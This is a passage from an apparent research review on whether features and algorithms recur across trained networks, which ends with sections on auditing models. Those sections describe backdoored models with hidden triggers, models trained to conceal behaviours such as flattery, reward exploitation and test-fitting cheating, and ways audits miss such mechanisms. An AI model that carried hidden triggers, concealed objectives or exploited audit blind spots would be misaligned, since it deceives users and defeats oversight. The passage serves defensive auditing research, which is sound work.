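These results all concern dictionary seeds. The 96 dictionaries describe one network in one set of coordinates, so their directions can be compared directly. To test whether the subspaces recur in separately trained networks, researchers would first have to align the networks' coordinates. If the subspaces do recur, the intermediate view would fit well, because the subspace would be the shared family and the particular directions would be details of one analysis.

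Other recent evidence suggests that dictionaries are less arbitrary than the 30 per cent figure implies. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose that a model has a fixed set of basic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common in the training data. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had a match in each of five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features, while the figure for principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, was at most 15 per cent. On this theory, a rare feature may be missing from a reference network's dictionary simply because the dictionary is too small or its training text seldom contains the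 feature.

### Comparing the figures

| Study | Units | What differed | Measure | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | all MLP neurons | network seed | share with excess correlation above 0.5 | 1–5% | mixed neurons, already subtracted |
| Lan and colleagues | selected feature pairs | model size | average canonical correlation of directions | 0.70 | 0.009 for random pairs |
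| Wang and colleagues | all features | architecture and dictionary | average best correlation of activations | 0.68 | about 0.2 for a random dictionary |
| Wang and colleagues | all features | network seed and dictionary | same | 0.73 | 0.81 for a new dictionary seed alone |
| Paulo and Belrose | all features | dictionary seed | share in common | 30% | 100% if dictionaries were reproducible |
| McCann | all features | network seed | share with cosine above 0.5 | at least 98% | none |
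| McCann | all features | network seed, after rotation | share with activation correlation above 0.5 | 15–51% | 0–8% before rotation |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | all features | dictionary seed | average share of dictionaries with a match | 75% | far fewer stable features in an untrained model |

These figures measure different things. An average correlation of 0.68 does not mean that 68 per cent of features recur. The share that recurs depends on the threshold, and for Pythia and Mamba it is more than half at 0.7 but could be little more than a quarter at 0.95. The denominators also differ, since Lan and colleagues scored only the pairs left after their selection, while Gurnee and colleagues counted every neuron.

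Chance affects each figure differently too. Wang and colleagues searched all 24 of Mamba's layers, which made a close match by chance more likely. The chance level can also depend on the models. Shi and colleagues found that, for scores that keep only the best pair of layers, it rises with the number of dimensions the activations effectively use. Subtracting one study's baseline from another study's result would therefore be meaningless.

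The three averages from Wang and colleagues are the easiest to compare because they come from one measure applied to the same Pythia features. Extending that design to several networks, with several dictionaries for each and an untrained network as a control, would give a better estimate of how many features recur. The number to report would be how much lower the match is between networks than between two dictionaries for the same network.

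## How training data and seed decide which algorithm is learned

The value of reference networks depends on why networks learn different algorithms. If the training data determine the algorithm, researchers can choose reference networks trained on data like the target's. If chance determines it, even networks trained with the same recipe may learn different algorithms, and researchers can use reference networks only to learn how common each algorithm is.

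### Recalling old tasks or inferring new ones

The effect of data is easiest to see in artificial tasks, where researchers can change one property of the data and leave the rest alone. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression problems. In each problem, the output is a weighted sum of eight inputs plus noise, and the weights are hidden. The network receives up to 16 examples and has to predict the output for each new input. Each set of eight weights is one task. The team generated all the training sequences from a finite set of tasks and varied the size of that set, which they call the task diversity.

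A network can solve these problems in two ways. It can recall the training tasks and average their weights, giving more influence to the tasks that fit the examples better:

*ŵ* = Σ *wᵢ* exp(−*Eᵢ*/2*σ*²) / Σ exp(−*Eᵢ*/2*σ*²)

Here *wᵢ* holds the weights of training task *i*, *Eᵢ* is the sum of its squared errors on the examples, and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. Or it can infer the weights from the examples alone by ridge regression, which fits a line while pulling the estimate slightly towards zero:

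*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *σ*²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

where *X* holds the inputs and *y* the outputs. Recall gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks, and ridge regression gives the lowest possible error on new ones.

An example with a single weight shows how recall and ridge regression differ. Suppose the training tasks had weights of 1 and 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and a new task has a weight of 2.4. The network receives four examples, each with an input of 1 and an output of 2.4. Recall gives 3.00, because 3 fits much better than 1, and ridge regression gives 2.26. With more examples, ridge regression would approach 2.4 but recall would stay at 3.

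With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers performed like the recall algorithm. With more tasks, they moved gradually towards ridge regression. The team then kept the number of tasks fixed and trained on more sequences from each. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra sequences moved the transformers towards recall or away from ridge regression. Above it, the extra sequences made them more like ridge regression, even though recall would have had a lower training error.

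These comparisons concern the networks' predictions, not their circuits, but there is some evidence that the weights differ too. Networks trained on many tasks were in the same low-error region of weight space as a network trained on an unlimited number of tasks. High-error barriers separated networks trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks from the unlimited-task network.

The threshold also depends on the rest of the setup. For a smaller transformer, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay, which made attention heads more stable in the networks of Bali and colleagues, lowered the threshold. Raising the number of hidden weights from 8 to 32 roughly quadrupled it.

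### Four algorithms for one kind of sequence

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) reports a richer set of algorithms in two-layer transformers that learned to continue sequences from Markov chains. Each chain had ten states and its own transition probabilities. The number of chains in the training data ranged from 4 to 2,048, and each training sequence came from one of them.

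Four algorithms accounted for most of the networks' predictions. They differ in whether they recall the training chains and in which statistics of the prompt they use:

| | Frequencies of single tokens | Frequencies of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | favours training chains whose long-run token frequencies fit the prompt | favours training chains whose transition probabilities fit the prompt |
| Inference | predicts tokens in proportion to their frequency in the prompt | predicts tokens that followed the current token earlier in the prompt |

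For example, in the prompt "A B A B A C A B A", A is the most common token, so inference from single tokens gives it the highest probability, 5/9. Inference from pairs favours B, which followed A three times out of four.

The team used two tests to tell the algorithms apart. First, they shuffled the prompt, which leaves the frequencies of single tokens unchanged but disrupts the pairs, so it should harm only networks that rely on pairs. Second, to detect recall, they gave the networks sequences from a new chain and checked whether the predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random ones.

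The algorithm a network used depended on the number of chains in its training data and how long it trained. Networks used recall when there were few chains, and inference from pairs when there were many chains and enough training. With an intermediate number of chains, they started with recall, switched to inference and then slowly returned to recall. Changing only the length of the prompt could also change which algorithm best described a trained network, so two researchers could report different algorithms for the same network if one used longer prompts.

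Changes to the architecture altered the conditions under which the network learned each algorithm. When the team made the embeddings four times as wide, inference from pairs required 16 times as many chains, presumably because the wider network could memorise chains more easily. When each token also recorded the latest transition, the network no longer learned recall from single tokens, because recall from pairs was now simpler as well as more accurate.

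Near the borders, a network may not use a single algorithm. Park and colleagues could reproduce its predictions almost perfectly as a weighted average of all four algorithms. In a preliminary analysis of the networks' internals, they could also reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities from MLP neurons when a network used recall, but not when it used inference from pairs.

### Predicting the switch

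Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose a formula for when the switch between recall and inference occurs. They treat training as a Bayesian comparison of the two algorithms, in which recall fits the training data better but inference is simpler. After *N* training steps, the log odds in favour of recall are

*η* = *γN*¹⁻ᵅ Δ*L* − log 2 × (*K*ᵣᵝ − *K*ᵢᵝ)

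Δ*L* is inference's average error on the training data minus recall's. *K*ᵣ and *K*ᵢ are the complexities of recall and inference, each defined as the length of the shortest program that carries out the algorithm. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so the team estimated it by compressing the algorithm's code and data. Recall has to store every training task, so *K*ᵣ grows with task diversity. The constants *α*, *β* and *γ* describe how quickly evidence accumulates and how strongly the network favours simplicity.

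The network's predictions should then be a weighted average of the two algorithms' predictions, with a weight of 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶯ) on recall. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network uses inference. As *N* grows, the advantage in fit can overtake it. The switch occurs when *η* is zero, at

*N*\* = [log 2 × (*K*ᵣᵝ − *K*ᵢᵝ) / (*γ* Δ*L*)]^(1/(1 − *α*))

If *α* were 0.5, for instance, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training needed before the switch.

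The team tested the formula on regression, a classification task, and a task in which the network estimates the mix of coloured balls in an urn. They fitted the three constants to some combinations of diversity and training time, then predicted the networks' outputs for others. In regression, the predictions explained an average of 97 per cent of the variance. Wider networks had a smaller *β*, so they penalised complexity less and memorised more. This is consistent with the effect of width on the Markov chain networks.

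Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about very long training. In the urn task, networks kept moving slowly towards recall even when task diversity was high. On Wurgaft and colleagues' view, the diversity threshold is the level above which the switch to recall takes longer than anyone trains. Raventós and colleagues had tested for undertraining by giving their smaller network four times as many steps, and the threshold did not move. That test does not settle the disagreement, because the switch may need much more than four times the training, and the two results come from different tasks. If the formula is right, reference networks have to match the target's training time as well as its data.

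Researchers cannot use the formula to discover algorithms, because they have to know both candidates before they can calculate how well each fits and how complex it is. The formula also has no term for the seed.

### Two algorithms from the same data

Differences also arise when the data stay the same. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements and give their order after each one. They worked out how four possible algorithms would look under probing and patching, and found evidence for only two:

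- The associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements in each layer. After one layer, a position holds the combined effect of two rearrangements, after two layers four, and so on, so seven layers are enough for 100.
- The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd. With five objects, this reduces the possible orders from 120 to 60. It then finds the rest of the answer by combining rearrangements in a similar way.

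A linear probe could read the parity (even or odd) from early layers in networks of the second type, and some of their early attention heads attended mainly to odd rearrangements. In networks of the first type, the probe could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all, and no such heads appeared. Li and colleagues caution that these signs are necessary but not sufficient for each algorithm.

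The two types of network also made different errors, which suggests that their algorithms differ. Structural differences alone would not show this, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that structurally different copying circuits can use the same algorithm. On sequences longer than those in training, parity-associative networks still got the parity right at some lengths where they got the full order wrong. Associative networks stopped getting both right at the same length, and they generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative networks did.

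Both algorithms appeared even when training runs differed only in the order of the data. The group-operation networks had also varied with the seed, but mostly in which representations they used, whereas here chance affected which algorithm was learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Chance had less influence on Pythia models, which tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one if not. Model size made little difference.

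Li and colleagues could also steer which algorithm a model learned by adding an earlier stage of training. They generated documents from the symbols that stand for rearrangements, grouped by topic so that certain symbols tended to occur together. Models that first learned to predict these documents always learned the associative algorithm afterwards. Models that first learned to predict only the parity then learned the parity-associative algorithm, and this worked even for pretrained Pythia models. Training first on documents of random symbols did not change the proportion of models that learned each algorithm. Networks trained on the same final task can therefore split evenly between the two algorithms or all learn the same one, depending on what they learned before.

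### Equal test scores, different generalisation

Chance can also greatly affect a network trained on ordinary language. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

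On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time on average. The team then tested the models on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both use the same words. A model that relies on shared words would get every such case wrong. Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent across the models, though they were reasonably consistent in five of the test's six main categories.

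Some variation between seeds is only noise from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. Correcting for the choice of test examples reduced these to an estimated 0.21 and 2.08. Real differences between the trained networks therefore made up about 7 per cent of the variance for the smaller model and 86 per cent for the larger one. This noise can't explain the results on swapped sentences, because its standard deviation would be at most 5 points even with only 100 test sentences.

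McCoy and colleagues inferred each model's strategy from its errors, without looking for circuits. Later evidence from the models' weights makes two distinct groups more plausible. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the models that did relatively well on sentences with shared words lie in one low-error basin of weight space, and the others lie in a different one. The first group seems to use syntax, and the second treats a sentence much like an unordered collection of words.

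### Seeds near a boundary

These results suggest the hypothesis that seeds agree well inside a region, where one algorithm has a clear advantage, and differ more near its boundary, where small accidents of training can change the outcome. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues shows why this might happen. Suppose these accidents can shift the log odds by up to 1 in either direction. At the boundary, where the log odds are 0, the weight on recall could then be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73. Where the log odds are 5, it would stay between 0.98 and 1.00.

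Ootani trained networks to calculate *ab* + *cd* modulo 10, a task with 10,000 possible inputs. A run counted as a success if the network reached at least 70 per cent accuracy on inputs it had not seen in training.

| Share of inputs used in training | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 5 |
| 20% | 4 of 10 |
| 30% | 10 of 10 |
| 40% | 5 of 5 |

The seeds agreed at both ends of the range, but in between, individual runs mostly ended near either chance or perfect accuracy, so the distribution over seeds had two peaks. An average would describe hardly any of these runs, as with the simulated neurons that fire one spike per burst.

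Near the boundary, training twice from the same seed can produce different outcomes. When Ootani changed the number of processor threads on a simpler addition task, which affects only the rounding, the outcome changed for 49 of 300 seeds (16 per cent). Moving from a CPU to a GPU changed it for 19 of 100. If the two runs had been completely independent, we would expect changes in about 38 and 25 per cent of cases respectively, so the rounding removed much of the seed's influence on the outcome. Retraining a target network from its published seed might therefore produce a different solution.

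The experiment measured whether networks generalise, not which algorithm they use. Raventós and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Wurgaft and colleagues mapped algorithms by changing the training conditions instead of the seed. Li and colleagues compared algorithms across seeds but did not measure how far each recipe was from a boundary. The hypothesis fits all of these results, but its claim about algorithms is inferred from them together.

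Alternatively, every network near a boundary might contain a similar blend of two algorithms, as the weighted averages suggest. Seeds would then agree even at the boundary, but describing them all as using one algorithm would be wrong. Researchers could test this by training 20 seeds at each of several levels of task diversity and plotting how close each network is to recall. Two clusters at the boundary would indicate that the seeds split between the algorithms, and a single cluster in the middle would indicate a blend.

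The hypothesis is also easy to apply after the fact. Saying that the BERT models split because their recipe was near a boundary explains nothing without independent evidence of where the boundary is. A better test is to change the data slightly and see whether the models then agree. The networks that first learned from topic-based documents come closest to passing this test, although that change was not slight.

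### Choosing reference networks

The maps partly solve the reference-class problem by showing which differences between recipes matter. Architecture and data can't be matched separately. Suppose the target is the larger regression transformer of Raventós and colleagues, trained on 8,192 tasks. That is fewer tasks than its threshold, so training on more sequences moves it away from ridge regression. The smaller transformer has a threshold below 8,192 tasks, so more training moves it towards ridge regression. Using it as the reference network would therefore suggest the wrong algorithm, even though its data match the target's exactly. A smaller reference network may need fewer tasks to be in the same region of the map as the target.

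Researchers should also train some reference networks on slightly different data, for instance with half as many tasks and with twice as many. If the same algorithm appears in all of them, the target is probably well inside a region, and recurrence is good evidence about it. If the algorithms differ, the target may be near a boundary. Finding the same algorithm in a few networks trained with the same recipe is weaker evidence, because even if 45 per cent of runs used another algorithm, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of five runs used it.

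When networks trained from different seeds learn different algorithms, reference networks still help identify the candidate algorithms and the tests that distinguish them. For a GPT-2 model trained on rearrangements, seeds split evenly between two algorithms, so each has a probability of about 1/2, and a parity probe on the target can then help decide between them. Checkpoints saved during the target's training can also help, because networks that end up with the parity-associative algorithm learn to predict the parity over the whole sequence before they learn the full order, while the others learn both together.

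### Placing a large model on the map

Researchers choose the number of tasks in the artificial settings, but they usually don't know it for a large language model. Many developers don't publish their training data, and Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks and measure its diversity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* counts how often each token occurs in Pythia's public training text, but counting tasks is harder because someone must first decide whether, say, translating a menu and translating a contract are one task or two. The number of tasks may also differ between abilities, so a model could recall in one domain and infer in another.

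Matching only the training data that seem relevant to a task may not be enough. Li and colleagues' topic-based documents contained no rearrangement problems, yet they determined which algorithm the models later used to solve such problems. Anyone who wants reference networks for a fine-tuned model would therefore need to know about its pretraining too, including the parts that seem unrelated to the task.

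The target's behaviour can partly make up for this. A model that recalls training problems will bias its answer to a new problem towards the nearest familiar one, as in the regression example, where the estimate stayed at 3 when the true weight was 2.4. Researchers can give the model problems unlikely to have been in its training data and check whether its errors shrink as they add examples to the prompt. They should use several prompt lengths, since the algorithm may change with length.

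## Auditing a model for a mechanism that others lack

Most of the researchers discussed so far wanted to know how different networks perform the same task. Safety auditors often look for something peculiar to one model, such as a trigger for harmful behaviour or a hidden objective. The recurrence criterion is a poor guide for them because the explanations that recur across networks usually describe harmless mechanisms.

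Suppose a model writes secure code but adds vulnerabilities when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. One explanation describes only the ordinary mechanism for writing code, and another adds a branch that the phrase activates. Both fit every test that leaves out the phrase. All the reference networks have the ordinary mechanism but none has the branch, so the criterion selects the first explanation, even though it is false.

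One test with the right phrase would break the tie, and the criterion would no longer apply. But the auditor doesn't know the phrase, and someone who has accepted the innocent explanation has little reason to keep looking for the phrase. Whoever planted the trigger may also have created the tie deliberately, by training the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

### How the preference enters an audit

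Auditors may favour shared mechanisms without stating the recurrence criterion, because they can't examine every part of a large model and the parts with known counterparts in other models are the easiest to interpret. But few neurons recur across language models, and in deeper layers the attention heads that Bali and colleagues found hardest to match may matter more than their neighbours. An audit limited to the familiar parts would therefore leave out most of the model.

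Auditors can also go wrong by giving a feature the same label as its counterpart in a reference model that researchers have already studied. Suppose that, in a million tokens of text, a feature in the reference model fires on 990 tokens, all in requests for code. Its counterpart in the audited model fires on the same 990 tokens and on 10 more that belong to a trigger. The correlation between the two features is 0.995, so an auditor would probably label the audited model's feature "requests for code" and stop examining it. If the text did not contain the trigger, the correlation would be 1.

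Removing features without a counterpart may hardly affect a model's predictions, as was the case for the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2. But an auditor can't conclude from this that such features are noise, because removing a feature that matters only after a rare trigger would also leave the average prediction error almost unchanged.

An auditor may also look for a circuit that other researchers have described and stop once they find it. The result of a circuit search can depend heavily on its settings. In Mahale's study of GPT-2 small, the most common statement about the circuit came from 41.1 per cent of the settings that produced one, while Mahale's loosest standard for a regulatory filing required 80 per cent. An auditor who expects a particular circuit could probably find settings that return something like it. Even a correct match would not rule out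 a second circuit that takes over in unusual conditions.

### When an unlikely mechanism deserves an inquiry

It can be reasonable to believe that a model has no planted trigger, because most models probably don't have one. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a trigger, and that the evidence from the target favours a trigger by 50 to 1. The odds of a trigger then rise from 1:999 to 50:999, which is still a probability of only about 4.8 per cent.

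Whether to investigate further also depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the mechanism exists, and suppose that missing it would cost *C* times as much as a needless inquiry. If an inquiry would reliably find the mechanism, it is worthwhile when

*pC* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *p* > 1/(*C* + 1)

With *C* = 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. A probability of 4.8 per cent is above that, so the auditor should investigate even though the model probably lacks the mechanism.

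The same result is easier to see by counting whole models. Suppose a test always flags a model that has a trigger and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, so a flag is again 50 times as likely for a model with a trigger as for one without. If one model in 1,000 has a trigger, the test would flag that model and about 20 others. Investigating them all would mean about 20 needless inquiries, but ignoring them would miss the trigger, which is as bad as 100 needless inquiries.

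| Cost of a miss, in needless inquiries | Investigate above | Evidence needed, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 999 to 1 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 100 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 10 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | none |

Auditors can then use stronger tests. If a second, independent test also favours a trigger by 50 to 1, the probability of a trigger rises from 4.8 to about 71 per cent.

The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is hard to get from reference networks. If none of ten reference networks has the mechanism, Laplace's rule still gives the target a probability of 1/12, and it would take 998 networks without the mechanism to reach 1/1,000. Even then, the figure would be unreliable if someone may have tampered with the target, because the target would not be exchangeable with unaltered networks. Knowing who had access to the target and its training data would be more useful than testing more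 networks.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Reference networks are more useful to an auditor who looks for differences instead of similarities. Researchers call this model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed. The reference is often an earlier version of the same model, such as the one before fine-tuning. The two versions share most of their training, so the list of differences should be shorter than for two separately trained networks.

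In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this approach on models with planted triggers. One of these models acts as an ordinary assistant until a marker appears in the prompt, then repeats a hostile phrase. The team started with a dictionary of about 256,000 features for the original model. They trained the dictionary further in two steps, one that introduced the altered model and one that introduced data showing the hidden behaviour, and did this in both orders. They then looked for features whose directions changed sharply in the final step of both orders, a change that depends on both the model and the data.

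Of roughly 256,000 features, 169 met this standard. Anthropic's language model Claude flagged 12 per cent of them as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. Strengthening one of the features made the model repeat the phrase without the marker. Switching off that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the marker was present, but switching off 10 to 200 similar features did.

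As a control, the team kept the data but replaced the altered model with an ordinary pretrained one. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the features that changed sharply, even though this model had no trigger. These features mostly responded to single words, and strengthening them did not produce the hidden behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant features but raises many false alarms, so auditors have to check the flagged features by steering (strengthening or weakening a feature and watching what the model does). The method also requires data that show the hidden behaviour, which an auditor who doesn't know what to look for may not have.

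### Differences that a shared dictionary hides

A crosscoder compares two models without this requirement. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both models. Each feature has a single strength *fᵢ* for a given input but a separate direction in each model:

*x*ᴬ ≈ *b*ᴬ + Σ *fᵢ dᵢ*ᴬ and *x*ᴮ ≈ *b*ᴮ + Σ *fᵢ dᵢ*ᴮ

Here *x*ᴬ and *x*ᴮ are the two models' activations. If *dᵢ*ᴮ is close to zero, feature *i* contributes almost nothing to the description of model B and seems exclusive to model A.

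In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why crosscoders tend to overlook differences between models. Suppose a feature removes 5 units of error from each model it describes, and the penalty for using it is 3 units per model. A feature shared by two models then has a net benefit of 4 units, and an exclusive one only 2. Dictionaries are too small to hold everything a large model represents, so exclusive features are more likely to be left out. An exclusive feature can make up the difference by being active more often, which usually means combining several unrelated properties.

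In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. An auditor who discarded hard-to-interpret features would therefore lose many that describe how the models differ.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed this by reserving about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for what the models share and lowering the penalty for using them, which left more of the remaining features free to describe differences. When they compared a model that had a planted trigger with one that did not, most of the features exclusive to one model were interpretable, and about 90 per cent of these related to the planted behaviour. They describe the work as preliminary and caution that the features may reflect superficial differences in representation rather than differences in how the models process information.

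### Differences that the dictionary invents

The method can also make the opposite mistake. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder reported 3,176 features exclusive to the chat version, but most of them were not. There were two causes:

- The penalty can shrink a feature's direction in the base model to zero, even though the base model represents the feature weakly.
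- The dictionary can describe the same concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of others in the base model.

To detect such cases, the team took each feature's direction in the chat model and looked for the multiple of it that best fits a model's activations. This is the value of *β* that minimises

Σ ‖*β fᵢ*(*x*) *dᵢ* − *h*(*x*)‖²

where *h*(*x*) is the model's activation on input *x* and the sum runs over many inputs. They calculated *β* for both models and divided the base model's value by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both.

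They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text and does not penalise the length of the directions. Most of the features that appeared exclusive in this version passed the check.

The team then tested whether the exclusive features affect behaviour. They added these features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. Of the 3,176 features ranked most exclusive in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the higher-ranked half closed 50 per cent of the gap near the start of a response, and the lower-ranked half closed 6 per cent. In the standard crosscoder, the higher-ranked half did no better than the lower-ranked half.

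The correction does not remove every false alarm. Minder and colleagues could not tell a new feature from an old one that the chat model uses in different circumstances. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can also make an old feature look new by rotating its direction, and they advise treating exclusive features as hypotheses. An auditor who can't inspect the models' activations can compare their responses instead. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Kempf and colleagues in which a language model summarised the differences between two models' responses. This method matched one based on sparse autoencoders on many measures and found more abstract differences in behaviour.

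### Comparing models from different developers

A new model may have no predecessor that an auditor can inspect. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore adapted the crosscoder to models with different architectures. Their version sets aside part of the dictionary for each model, so a feature in model A's part can't help describe model B. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the standard version to a bilingual dictionary that forces a translation for every word. Such a dictionary might translate the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", and an editor would not notice that the concept was new.

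On artificial data with known features, their version recovered more of the features exclusive to one model than the standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false alarms. They accept this because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one, the same reasoning as in the decision example.

They then compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One feature in Qwen's part of the dictionary controlled agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. When they weakened it, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. The crosscoder found this feature in all five training runs, but some narrower political features appeared in only two or three. In another comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. They had not known about this difference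 in advance, so the method can find differences that nobody was looking for.

Most of the features in the exclusive parts matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. Even a real difference may be narrower than it sounds. For example, Llama has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's, but it may well understand the Party's positions.

Developers have used model diffing to some extent in their own audits. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes using it to track how behaviour related to the model's awareness of being tested emerged during training. As of March 2026, the team had not applied the cross-architecture version to frontier models.

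### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how developers score its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the objective. This shows that an audit can succeed, but each person can audit a given model only once, and results from one model may not apply to others.

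Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 test models by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring one country's interests. Half of the models learned from example conversations and half from documents describing the behaviour. The team then trained each model, either weakly or strongly, not to admit its behaviour. An AI agent carried out 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

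The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools generated many varied prompts for the agent and raised its success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. The effect of tools that read or alter activations depended much more on how the model had learned its behaviour. These tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered success by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

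Useful evidence did not always lead the agent to the right answer. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder pointed to features for regulation and criticism of government, and the agent's successes rose from 1 to 8 out of 16. For a model that cheated on programming problems by writing answers to fit the tests, the autoencoder highlighted features for competitive programming, but the agent asked only general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

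The sparse autoencoder appears to be one released publicly for the original Llama 3.3 70B. If so, it could describe the altered models only in terms of features they shared with the original, not features that the fine-tuning created. It is unclear how much this affected the results.

None of the tools compared the altered models with the original Llama, though doing so might have worked well. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents limited to prompting. But narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces, so both kinds of audit may be harder when an unwanted behaviour emerges gradually from a model's main training.

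### Unwanted mechanisms that recur

An audit that looks only for differences between models can miss unwanted mechanisms that they share. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared each of two related Chinese models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, with an American model, and found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in both Chinese models. If they had compared the two Chinese models with each other, the feature would probably have appeared in the shared part of the dictionary, where an auditor looking for differences would have ignored it. Auditors therefore need to compare a model with one from a different lineage as well as with its predecessor.

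Recurrence can also make unwanted mechanisms easier to find, because researchers who identify a mechanism in one model can look for it in others. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users and translated it for Qwen. They found the shared features whose directions in Llama were most similar to it, then averaged those features' directions in Qwen, giving more weight to features that were more similar in Llama. Adding the result to Qwen's activations produced very similar flattery. This shows that the translated direction can cause flattery in Qwen, but not that Qwen uses it when it flatters users without intervention.

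If the same flaw in training affects many models, recurrence is a reason for suspicion. Suppose researchers find a harmful mechanism in eight of ten models fine-tuned on the same faulty data. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 9/12, or 0.75, that an eleventh such model has it too. That would justify investigating the eleventh model before anyone had tested it. If a harmful and an innocent explanation later fitted that model equally well, the recurrence criterion would favour the harmful one.
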